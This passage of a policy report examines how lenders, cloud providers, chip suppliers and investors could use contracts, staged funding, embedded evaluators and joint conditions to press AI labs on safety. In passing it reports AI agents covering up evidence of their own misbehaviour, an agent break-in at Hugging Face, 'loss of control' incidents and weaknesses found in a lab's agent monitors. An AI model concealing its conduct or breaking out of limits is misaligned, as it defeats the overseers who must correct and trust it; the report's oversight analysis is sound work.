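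Shift reports that banks with a minor share of a loan have had an outsized influence on the other lenders when they had recognised expertise in social impacts. Companies have also brought the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, into projects as a small lender so that they could cite its standards in the contracts. AI safety has no equivalent lender whose standards other banks already accept.

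Banks get another chance to negotiate conditions when a credit line expires and the lab wants a new one. Under its original terms, OpenAI's credit line expires in October 2027. But a bank that lends to a lab may also hope to earn much larger fees from selling the lab's shares, so it won't want to be more demanding than other lenders.

### Bonds and convertible notes

Bondholders have even less say once they have bought the bonds. The company receives all the money at once, so they have no later payments to withhold. They are also scattered, and demanding early repayment after a default usually requires holders of about a quarter of the bonds by value.

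Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Companies with such ratings generally have to promise more than stronger borrowers do, but the promises concern further debt, asset sales and payments to shareholders rather than safety. A fund worried about safety would do better to ask about it while the company is still selling the bonds.

In one respect, a lender should have more reason than a shareholder to favor caution. A bondholder earns the same interest whether Anthropic grows tenfold or merely survives, so it has little to gain from a reckless release. But this incentive applies only to dangers that would leave Anthropic unable to pay. thezvi remarks that the stock and the bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone.

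Amazon has also lent to Anthropic through convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. It held $6.2 billion of them, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. thezvi already treats Anthropic's notes as converted for practical purposes. When its notes convert, Amazon gives up a lender's rights and gets nonvoting shares. Mint reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer.

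### Data-centre loans and the Equator Principles

Other companies owe much of the debt behind the labs. In November 2025 the Financial Times put borrowing by OpenAI's partners at about $100 billion, including loans still under discussion. OpenAI itself had borrowed very little.

Some of this money is project finance, in which banks lend to a company that owns a single data centre and expect repayment from its rent. The banks may control the project's accounts, approve its main contracts and take over if it fails. This gives them detailed influence over the building but hardly any over the tenant. The tenant's rent repays the loan, so the banks will want the lease to be hard to end. For example, neither side can cancel Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment except after a default, as CNA reported from the draft prospectus. An owner that objected to a model Anthropic was training on the equipment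 couldn't take the equipment back for that reason alone.

The Equator Principles are the main attempt to put social conditions into project loans. Banks wrote them in 2003 and have revised them several times. The 2020 version covers project finance for developments costing $10 million or more, and some large corporate loans tied to a single project. The bank grades each project by environmental and social risk. For the riskier grades, the borrower has to assess the harm, including harm to human rights, agree on a plan to deal with it, and promise in the loan contract to follow the plan and report on it. If the borrower breaks that promise, the bank first works with it on a remedy and may declare a default if that fails.

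The Equator Principles would cover an AI data centre's noise, water use and gas turbine exhaust, and the treatment of its construction workers. They wouldn't cover much of the harm that models trained there might cause, because they define a project as a development at an identified location, and the people harmed by a model could live anywhere. A general credit line such as OpenAI's falls outside the Principles.

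The Equator Principles have also lost the support that matters most for the labs, since JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left in 2024. The principles' record was already mixed. Most of the banks behind the Dakota Access Pipeline had signed up to them, but the oil pipeline still went ahead over the objections of the Standing Rock Sioux. Shift cites BankTrack's estimate that protests against the pipeline cost the banks between $8 billion and $20 billion in withdrawn deposits.

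### Rules on using the cloud

Cloud providers have the most direct contract terms. Amazon's published rules forbid customers from using its servers for illegal activity, encouraging violence or breaking into other people's systems. Its standard agreement lets it suspend customers immediately upon notice if their use creates a security risk for Amazon or anyone else. An AI agent that hacked another company from Amazon's machines would seem to meet that test. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, though, so Anthropic's terms may differ.

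Amazon stopped hosting Parler in January 2021 under its rules for customers. Parler was a social network on which people had called for violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon had sent it 98 examples of posts encouraging violence over several weeks and decided that Parler had no effective way of complying with the rules. Parler sued, but a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, and the site was down for about a month. So a cloud provider can enforce its rules quickly, at least against a small customer.

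A provider can also suspend part of a service. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft switched off some of the unit's services in September but kept serving the rest of the defence ministry. An earlier review by the company had found no evidence of misuse, partly because Microsoft couldn't see everything its customers did. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data before Microsoft acted.

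A lab's cloud provider would have the same difficulty, since it doesn't normally read what customers store or train. A right to audit would help, but audit rights in cloud contracts mostly belong to customers, who want to check the provider's security. The rules also deal with misuse, so training a very capable model with poor containment breaks none of them until something escapes, and by then suspension may come too late.

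### Conditions on chips

A company that sells chips can attach conditions to the sale, but they are hard to enforce once the buyer resells the chips. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company can't use its patents to control a product after selling it. The company can still sue a buyer for breaking a contract, but not a later owner who never agreed to it. Many Nvidia chips pass through a server maker and then a cloud company before a lab uses them, so a condition in Nvidia's sales contract wouldn't bind the lab.

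Software offers a way around this, because companies license it rather than selling it outright. Nvidia has used a licence to restrict what people do with chips they own. Around the end of 2017, it changed the terms for the software that runs its cheaper gaming chips to forbid most use in data centres, which pushed businesses towards more expensive models. Its reason was commercial, but the method would also work for safety. Support is a similar tool, because a large cluster of chips needs software updates, repairs and spare parts for years.

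This leverage is much weaker than control of the servers. A lab could keep using the software it already has, with some loss of speed and reliability, and Nvidia might never find out what the lab was doing.

### Money paid in stages

An investor that pays in instalments can attach a condition to each one. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due first and the rest by the end of the year. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the remainder of its share in December.

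SoftBank's condition had a precise trigger, a date and a price, and OpenAI met it. But OpenAI already wanted to restructure, and earlier investors had made a similar demand, so SoftBank's condition wasn't the only pressure. SoftBank also didn't decide what the new structure looked like. OpenAI had first planned for its non-profit to give up control, but it dropped that idea in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and SoftBank still paid.

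The condition had nothing to do with human rights, and it encouraged a restructuring that some critics thought would make OpenAI less safe. But the condition shows that a lab will accept a deadline on a question as basic as its own legal form when $20 billion is at stake. A condition about outside testing would be far less intrusive.

Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. According to Mint, it agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. This condition rewards Anthropic for growing. Amazon could have made the instalments depend on safety as well, and under Question 45 the time to seek that condition was during the negotiation.

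### What the cloud companies asked for

The best evidence of what backers can get by bargaining comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 it ordered the companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published a report a year later.

The cloud companies obtained shares or a claim on revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to keep the lab from dealing with others. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud service, and the investors gained access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff worried that these terms could make it costly for a lab to change provider and harder for other AI developers to get computing power, but they did not find that anyone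 had broken the law.

The FTC wasn't studying safety, but its findings mean a cloud company can't easily claim that a lab would refuse to share confidential information, since the labs shared plenty of it. A company with rights to information and consultation will also struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about a danger, and whether it could have known counts under the UN human rights office's test for contribution. The contracts have changed a good deal since the study, particularly OpenAI's, so the FTC's report can't establish what rights each company holds now.

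### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

In a take-or-pay commitment, the customer promises to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic's September draft prospectus included $518 billion in planned spending, about 80 per cent of which was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA. Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it promised. Its contract with Amazon has the same rule and sets a minimum of $110 billion by April 2036. Anthropic can leave that contract only if Amazon commits a material breach, and its Microsoft contract is similar.

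Under these terms, Anthropic can't threaten to take its business elsewhere, and it must keep paying even if it decides to slow down. Suppose it halved its use of Amazon's servers for six months to study a worrying model. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, so about $2.75 billion of capacity would stand idle. If the contract counts only the ten-year total, Anthropic could make up the difference later at little cost. If it also sets yearly minimums, Anthropic would lose that money. Either way, Anthropic has a reason to use the servers it has committed to pay for. The founders have reserved the option of moving slowly for safety, and each new commitment like this makes that option more expensive. This is close to locking in terms that increase the risk, as described in Question 45.

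Take-or-pay discourages a supplier from cutting off service but gives it no good excuse for staying silent. If Amazon persuades Anthropic to delay a training run, Amazon still gets its minimum payment, so it loses less by asking than it would under an ordinary contract. If Amazon cuts off the servers itself, Anthropic may call that a material breach and walk away from what remains of the $110 billion, and Amazon would then need a rule on use that clearly covered the case. Amazon does lose something even by asking, because it earns more if Anthropic goes beyond the minimum and its shares in Anthropic benefit from fast growth.

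### The SpaceX agreement

SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic on 3 May 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the terms from SpaceX's stock market filing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The companies amended and added to the agreements until October, by which time the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion.

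The exit terms are more complicated than in the May summary. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), Anthropic's October prospectus describes initial periods, ending in January and March 2027, during which neither company can cancel. After that, either can end each contract with 90 days' written notice. Notice given on the first possible day would end the contracts around late April and late June 2027. Anthropic repeated these terms in an amended prospectus on 10 November.

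The $120.5 billion is a maximum. From December onwards, Anthropic is bound to pay only about $15 billion to $22 billion, which is five to seven months at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month.

The notice period matters because Anthropic normally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. With 90 days' notice, it could face 9 to 15 months without a full replacement. SpaceX could end the contract without proving that Anthropic had done anything wrong, whereas Amazon would need a breach. In that sense SpaceX has the strongest exit right of any large supplier in Anthropic's filings. But Anthropic can leave on the same terms, which limits SpaceX's leverage once Anthropic has arranged other capacity.

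SpaceX didn't seek this right for human rights reasons. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports Musk as saying that SpaceX had requested the short term, and that the deal might end or continue at a lower, equal or higher price. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, suggesting that the contracts would end by mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Nobody has reported a notice of cancellation.

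### The right to reclaim capacity

Musk also wrote in a post on X in May that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post, which was a reply to another user. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition wasn't in the official press release, and Euronews (2026) added a few days later that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract.

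So far, the filings don't support it. Willison (2026) later quoted the passage on the agreements from SpaceX's filing, which includes the 90-day notice but no condition about harm. Infobae's account of Anthropic's prospectus and the passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* cover money and dates but not harm.

A company can leave clauses out of a summary, so the right to reclaim may still exist. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the actual agreement. US rules generally let a company keep an ordinary contract private unless its business substantially depends on it. Anthropic's payments are about $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. Until somebody produces the clause, the only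 evidence for the right is a public statement by Musk.

Even if the clause exists, it would add little. Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can leave for any reason, so a condition about harm would only save it the 90 days. The wording is also poor. It covers only harm that an AI has already done, so SpaceX could not invoke it over the danger of harm. A breach of a few thousand people's medical records may not count as harm to "humanity". And if a criminal uses Claude to write malicious software, it is unclear whether the AI or the criminal engaged in the action.

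Vagueness might make a lab more cautious if the lab knew what kind of conduct to avoid. Anthropic doesn't know whether SpaceX objects to cyber capabilities, surveillance or fast development in general, so it can't do anything in particular to comply. The sensible response to that unpredictability is to rent elsewhere, and SpaceX's leverage would shrink as Anthropic did so.

SpaceX's contract with Google shows that SpaceX can write precise terms. Cape Fear Advisors describes a deadline of 30 September 2026 for SpaceX to deliver about 110,000 chips, with a month's grace. If SpaceX still fell short, Google could leave, or take fewer chips and pay proportionately less. No comparable terms are public on what would count as harm, how anyone would measure it, or how long Anthropic would have to fix it. By October, Anthropic's prospectus cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what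 autonomous AI can do wrong, so the amendments signed that month were an obvious opportunity to add such terms.

### When the judge is a rival

Willison presumes that Musk would decide what harms humanity, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's lab, xAI, would gain from Anthropic's troubles. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* reports that when a user on X suggested Musk could cripple Anthropic by withdrawing its computing power, Musk answered "That's not my style". Anthropic has no way to hold him to that.

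His judgement could also be biased the other way. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Rivalry may lead him to see harm where there is none, but this income may make him reluctant to look for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the same conflict, since they all supply Anthropic and compete with it.

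Anthropic could challenge a suspension in court. US judges generally expect a company with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, but bad faith is hard to prove and a trial can take years. To keep its servers running, Anthropic would need an emergency order within days, which Parler failed to get. The supplier's decision would probably stand long enough to do most of the damage.

Rivalry also hinders inspection. Business Standard reports that the cloud companies can already see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate computing power. If Google's staff audited the next Claude for dangerous abilities, they would learn how good it was before it went on sale. Anthropic would have a legitimate reason to refuse the audit, but it could also use that reason to avoid revealing bad results.

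An outside judge would deal with much of this, and Microsoft and OpenAI have already accepted one on a commercial question. Microsoft's rights under their agreements depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most valuable work. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim by OpenAI. A supplier could rely on outsiders in the same way to decide whether a lab had broken a safety term. Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company, according to thezvi. If a contract referred to their findings, the supplier would learn whether the lab had passed without seeing how the model worked.

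Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment in them. A property company with no AI lab would judge Anthropic more fairly than Google or SpaceX would. But it would probably know even less about what Anthropic was training, and under leases like Broadcom's it couldn't take the equipment back unless Anthropic defaulted.

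## Capacity-building and reputation as leverage

A contract penalty works only if the lab can do what the contract requires. A lab with too few security engineers will break a promise to contain its agents, and the penalty won't supply more engineers. The Commentary to Principle 19 suggests that a company short of leverage can gain some by offering capacity-building, which means giving a partner the skills, tools, staff or money it needs to prevent harm. Peace Brigades International's fact sheet lists capacity-building alongside much harsher steps, such as surprise audits and cancelled orders.

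### How help becomes leverage

Sometimes help changes a harmful practice directly. If a factory underpays overtime because it keeps poor records, a buyer that installs a reliable timekeeping system may solve most of the problem. More often the effect is indirect. A cloud provider's engineers who spend three months repairing a lab's access controls learn things about how the lab runs its agents that a questionnaire would not reveal. They also gain standing, because a lab's security chief is more likely to listen to people who helped with the last incident.

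Under OHCHR's test for banks, a provider may have contributed to harm if its engineers noticed a dangerous gap beforehand and kept quiet. A provider that refused to look for such gaps cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

Capacity-building differs from general funding in what the money pays for. An investor that puts $100 million into a lab's general account may be paying for more chips, which the lab may use to train a riskier model. The same sum would be capacity-building if it paid for a security team that the lab hadn't planned to hire. Commercial rewards, such as a lower sales fee for labs that accept outside testing, differ from both because they make a lab more willing to do something it could already do.

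The United Nations Interpretive Guide lists all of these under factor (d), as things a company can offer to encourage better conduct. That makes some sense, since a lab may want the help for its own reasons, and the helper can ask for something in return, such as a copy of the test results. But help mostly improves a partner's ability to be careful, and a lab that doesn't want to be more careful will accept the help and change little.

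### Training and inspection at Nike's suppliers

The best evidence comes from the factories that make Nike's clothes and shoes. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* used audits of more than 800 of them in 51 countries. Monitoring alone seemed to produce only limited results, despite Nike's considerable spending on inspections. Conditions improved more where Nike also worked on the causes of the problems, such as poor scheduling.

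*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) examined Nike's effort to train and encourage some of its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, a method of cutting waste such as defects, overproduction and waiting. The study covered more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries. It estimated the effect on labour standards by comparing changes at factories that adopted the method with changes at factories that hadn't.

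Factories that adopted lean manufacturing became 15 percentage points less likely to fail Nike's labour standards, which mainly reflect wages and working hours. One explanation is that the method relies on workers to spot and fix problems, so managers have more reason to treat them well. The study found no effect on health and safety standards. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Improve Working Conditions in the Developing World*, factories in China, Nike's largest supplier country, showed no measurable gain. Hainmueller said the reason was hard to pin down, but suggested that the method may work only where workers have a minimum of rights.

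Nike didn't choose the factories at random, so those that adopted the method may have been readier to improve. The researchers checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Gap got no improvement from badly rated factories through cooperation alone. This may not contradict the Nike result, because the Gap study compared factories just above and just below a cutoff, so it couldn't detect the effect of help that reached both groups. Nike was also teaching something that could save the factories money. The two results suggest that a company should combine help with a penalty. Shift warns that demands without help can push suppliers with thin margins and weak management into cheating to keep a customer.

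Labs have plenty of money and excellent engineers, so general training would add little. The Nike result carries over best where safer conduct also serves the lab's business. Containment does, because an escaped agent can expose the lab to lawsuits and leak its secrets, but slower releases usually don't. The Nike result did not extend to health and safety, so a cloud provider that teaches a lab to isolate its agents shouldn't expect the lab to get better at testing for biological weapons.

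### What each backer could offer

Cloud providers know a lot about containment. Keeping an AI agent inside its server takes limits on network access, narrow permissions, passwords that expire quickly and alarms that staff respond to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already do this for banks and governments. They could try to break out of a lab's test environment, and they could store a copy of the lab's activity logs where its agents can't reach it. Storing the logs may soon matter more, because METR's *Updates* list an October 2026 warning that AI agents were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that assesses advanced AI systems.

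In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had together found five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. Microsoft tracks such groups as part of its business, so it had knowledge that OpenAI lacked. But the work concerned misuse by outsiders, and it didn't change how OpenAI tested or contained its models.

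The two companies also had a joint board to review the safety of releases. In 2022 Microsoft, the backer, tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft then confirmed it.

Chip suppliers can make models harder to steal, which matters for human rights because thieves can strip out a model's safeguards and use it for fraud or hacking. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can keep a model encrypted during processing, so an intruder on the server can't simply copy it. Nvidia's engineers could help labs use this feature everywhere with little loss of speed. Researchers have also proposed chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their work, which would let an outsider check a lab's claim to have paused a training run. Such chips would take years to develop, and only chipmakers could build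 in this feature.

Computing for safety research is the easiest thing for a cloud provider to supply. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had then secured to a team working on how to control much more capable AI. Jan Leike, who had led the team, later said that the company hadn't kept the promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman reaffirmed a 20 per cent pledge in 2024, but outsiders couldn't easily check it. A cloud provider could reserve servers in an account that only safety researchers can use, and check whether they use them. One per cent of Anthropic's average minimum payment to Amazon would be $110 million a year.

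Banks and investors are familiar with auditing and its safeguards. For example, US law bars accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, because they would end up checking their own work. AI labs and their evaluators are only starting to deal with this problem.

Insurance is harder. Insurers have a strong reason to inspect because they pay when things go wrong. In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent inspectors to examine steam boilers before covering them. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and nobody has comparable figures for AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is far less than the damage people fear. Financiers could help insurers write policies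 for more ordinary harms, such as data breaches caused by AI agents, and make an inspection a condition of cover.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have recently begun to accept help in the form of independent evaluation. In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing what they cover.

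According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic set four requirements for such evaluators: expertise, independence (no shares in Anthropic and no financial dependence on it), deep access and freedom to publish. Most of its other evaluators have much less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

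Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its findings. METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it extensive free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November to evaluate its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff, decides on their requests for access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation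 gets the full report, and Transluce will publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's decisions on them.

Transluce says that this is less than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the whole scheme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He is glad that the scheme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on its access could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against their users.

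Goodfire's part comes closest to capacity-building. Its researchers study the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's safety staff. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI safer, but outsiders should give less weight to Goodfire's good opinion of OpenAI than to METR's.

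Neither scheme shows that backers have leverage. Anthropic's scheme followed a public pledge by Amodei. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its own to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026. But the schemes show backers where more help is needed. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier lab and that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

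A backer could fund more evaluators at little cost. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could usefully spend about $5 million in 2026. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the value of a 5 per cent holding in Anthropic's Class A stock. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would find it harder to contribute, because they develop AI models themselves and METR refuses AI companies' money. They could instead give to a pooled fund that someone else controls, if the evaluators agreed.

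Money won't help much if the labs restrict outside evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. So a backer should also press for access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hadn't done so by September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Shareholders can't order the trustees to demand an audit, but they can ask why the trustees haven't.

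### Do labs already know better?

A lab could reply that it understands AI safety much better than a bank or a chipmaker does, and it would be right about the behaviour of its own models. A pension fund, for example, will not teach Anthropic how to detect a model that hides its intentions.

But many failures come from the way a lab runs its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Its example is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Testing the finished model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Large cloud companies have decades of experience with such controls.

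Labs also miss weaknesses in their own systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent one person each to do the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. METR's summaries don't include the severity of the flaws. Still, one or two outsiders found them within weeks at companies that employ many specialists.

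The objection is therefore a good reason for most backers not to judge models themselves. They can contribute what they know, such as security or audit, and pay specialists for the rest.

### Does help mostly speed up development?

Help can also speed up a lab's AI development. Suppose Google lends Anthropic 50 security engineers whom Anthropic would otherwise have hired. Anthropic then has the same security it would have had anyway, and more money for training. A research grant has the same effect if the lab would have done the research without it. Safety research can also have commercial value, as training chatbots to follow instructions did.

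Help can speed up a lab even if the lab wouldn't have paid for it. Better containment brings a training run forward if the lab is delaying the run until containment is good enough, but only makes the run safer if the lab was going to start it anyway. A backer therefore has to find out what the lab would do without the help, and the lab's record of pauses and incidents is better evidence of that than what the lab says.

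| Help | Does the lab know more already? | Does it speed development? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the lab's containment | Less about servers and networks | Only if the lab was waiting for it |
| Log storage outside the lab's control | No | Hardly |
| Protection against theft on the chip | No | Hardly |
| Independent evaluation | Often, but outsiders find what staff miss | No, and it may cause delay |
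| Audit and insurance for ordinary harms | No | Slightly, by reducing the cost of accidents |
| Safety engineers on loan | Usually | Yes, if the lab would have hired them |
| Computing for the lab's own safety team | Yes | Yes, if the lab can use it for other work |

Both objections are weakest against the first four kinds of help. The same is true of reserved computing if outside researchers control it, because the lab then can't quietly use it to train the next model. The chip that records its own work would probably withstand both objections too, if anyone builds it.

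### What a backer's name is worth

Factor (e) in Box 6 is the partner's reputation. A small clothing factory may win other customers because it supplies a famous brand. The largest labs are now famous themselves, so most of their backers add little to their reputation. If one of the banks on Anthropic's credit line dropped out, few customers would notice.

A backer's name matters more to a lab when people treat it as evidence of something they can't check themselves. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon may assume that Amazon has looked into Anthropic's security. If Amazon published its conditions for listing models and left one out for failing them, hospitals would take that seriously. A respected pension fund could have a similar effect on regulators and on engineers choosing between employers. Smaller labs gain more from a respected backer, so the backer's reputation gives it more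 leverage over them.

A backer can also do harm with its reputation by praising a lab's safety without examining it, which makes it easier for the lab to avoid harder questions. If abuse then comes to light and the backer stays silent, it is more exposed to the charge of complicity than a backer that never praised the lab.

A lab may gain more from its evaluators' reputations than from its backers'. When a lab announces that METR or Apollo is working inside it, the public assumes that the lab is under independent scrutiny. Both evaluators have kept the right to explain the limits of their work publicly, so they can reduce that reassurance. Even a backer with no reputation in AI safety can ask a lab to let in such a group without changing the group's terms.

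### Public criticism and withdrawal

Public criticism does the most damage when the critic had reasons to keep quiet. A competitor's complaint about Anthropic, such as Musk's mockery, proves little. A complaint from Amazon would cause widespread alarm, but it would also lower the value of Amazon's large stake in Anthropic, so Amazon would speak out only over something very serious.

Withdrawal works best when the investor gives its reason. If a fund sells its shares without comment, other investors will assume that it wanted the profit. Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, publishes the names of companies it excludes on ethical grounds, with the reasons. But public withdrawal is a weak threat when leaving a company would be too costly for the investor. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions during a review of the rules, after the finance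 minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

### How a stock listing changes this

A lab probably most needs respectable names behind it just before it lists. The banks that sell its shares put their names on the prospectus, and under US law they can be liable for false statements in it unless they made a reasonable investigation. OpenAI expects to list as early as 2027. In November 2026 California sued it, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A bank selling OpenAI's shares will have to look into those incidents, so it could ask for an independent report on them. OpenAI would find it awkward to look for a bank that asked for less.

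After a company lists its shares, criticism can immediately lower their price. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price. Suppose a charity with $50 million of its stock publishes a well-founded criticism and the price falls by 2 per cent. The charity loses $1 million, while Anthropic's value falls by about $22 billion and each of the seven founders loses about $400 million on paper. Many employees lose money too, and they can ask questions inside the company that shareholders can't. A small shareholder with a good reputation can therefore be a more credible critic than Amazon, because it has less money to lose by speaking.

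The charity has difficulty finding out what to criticise. Amazon and Google know far more about Anthropic, but their contracts probably oblige them to keep much of it confidential, and a listed company can't brief selected investors privately without restrictions. Published evaluations partly solve this. If METR publicly objects to a redaction, any shareholder can ask Anthropic about it the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so either could decline to renew an arrangement that embarrassed it, but shareholders would notice if this happened soon after a critical report.

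## Collective leverage and appeals to governments

A lab that dislikes one backer's demands can often find another backer, but switching doesn't help if the other backers make the same demands or the law imposes them. Factor (f) in Box 6 is a company's ability to get other companies or organisations to improve their conduct, and factor (g) is its ability to get a government to require better conduct.

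### Four suppliers and one lab

Suppose a lab needs 100 units of computing and rents 25 from each of four suppliers. Computing is scarce, but each supplier could find another 10 units at short notice. One supplier threatens to cut the lab off unless it lets outsiders test every new model before release. The lab refuses and replaces the 25 units it loses with capacity from the other three suppliers, which can offer up to 30 between them. The lab's testing doesn't change, and the supplier that made the demand loses a customer.

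If two suppliers set the condition, the lab loses 50 units and can replace only 20. If all four set it, the lab has no other supplier to turn to and will almost certainly run the tests. The table also shows a glut, in which each supplier could add 80 units.

| Suppliers setting the condition | Units left if the lab refuses, in a shortage | Units left if the lab refuses, in a glut |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
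| Two | 70 | 100 |
| Three | 35 | 100 |
| Four | 0 | 0 |

If a lab has four suppliers, two can do it a lot of damage on their own during a shortage, but during a glut one that stays out can defeat the other three. Anthropic buys from more than four suppliers, but Amazon, Google, Broadcom, SpaceX and Microsoft account for about 60 per cent of its commitments. Anthropic would have found it hard to escape a condition set by all five in 2026, though there is no public sign that they have discussed one.

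One reason is the free-rider problem. Everybody gains if the lab tests its models, including suppliers that never asked it to, but a supplier that does ask risks losing the lab's business to rivals. So each supplier wants the condition to exist but would like someone else to impose it. The shortage reduces this problem too, because a supplier that loses the lab can quickly rent the same servers to another customer.

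A supplier can reduce its risk by making its promise conditional, for example by announcing that it will require the tests as soon as two other large suppliers do. If nobody follows, it loses nothing. Keeping everyone to the agreement afterwards is harder. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands dealt with this by signing the Bangladesh Accord with trade unions. Shift's *Markets where regulations fall below human rights standards* describes the Accord as legally binding, with independent inspections, public reporting and a way for workers to raise safety concerns. A brand couldn't quietly drop out once public attention faded, whereas the backers of AI labs have no comparable agreement.

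### Letters from pension funds

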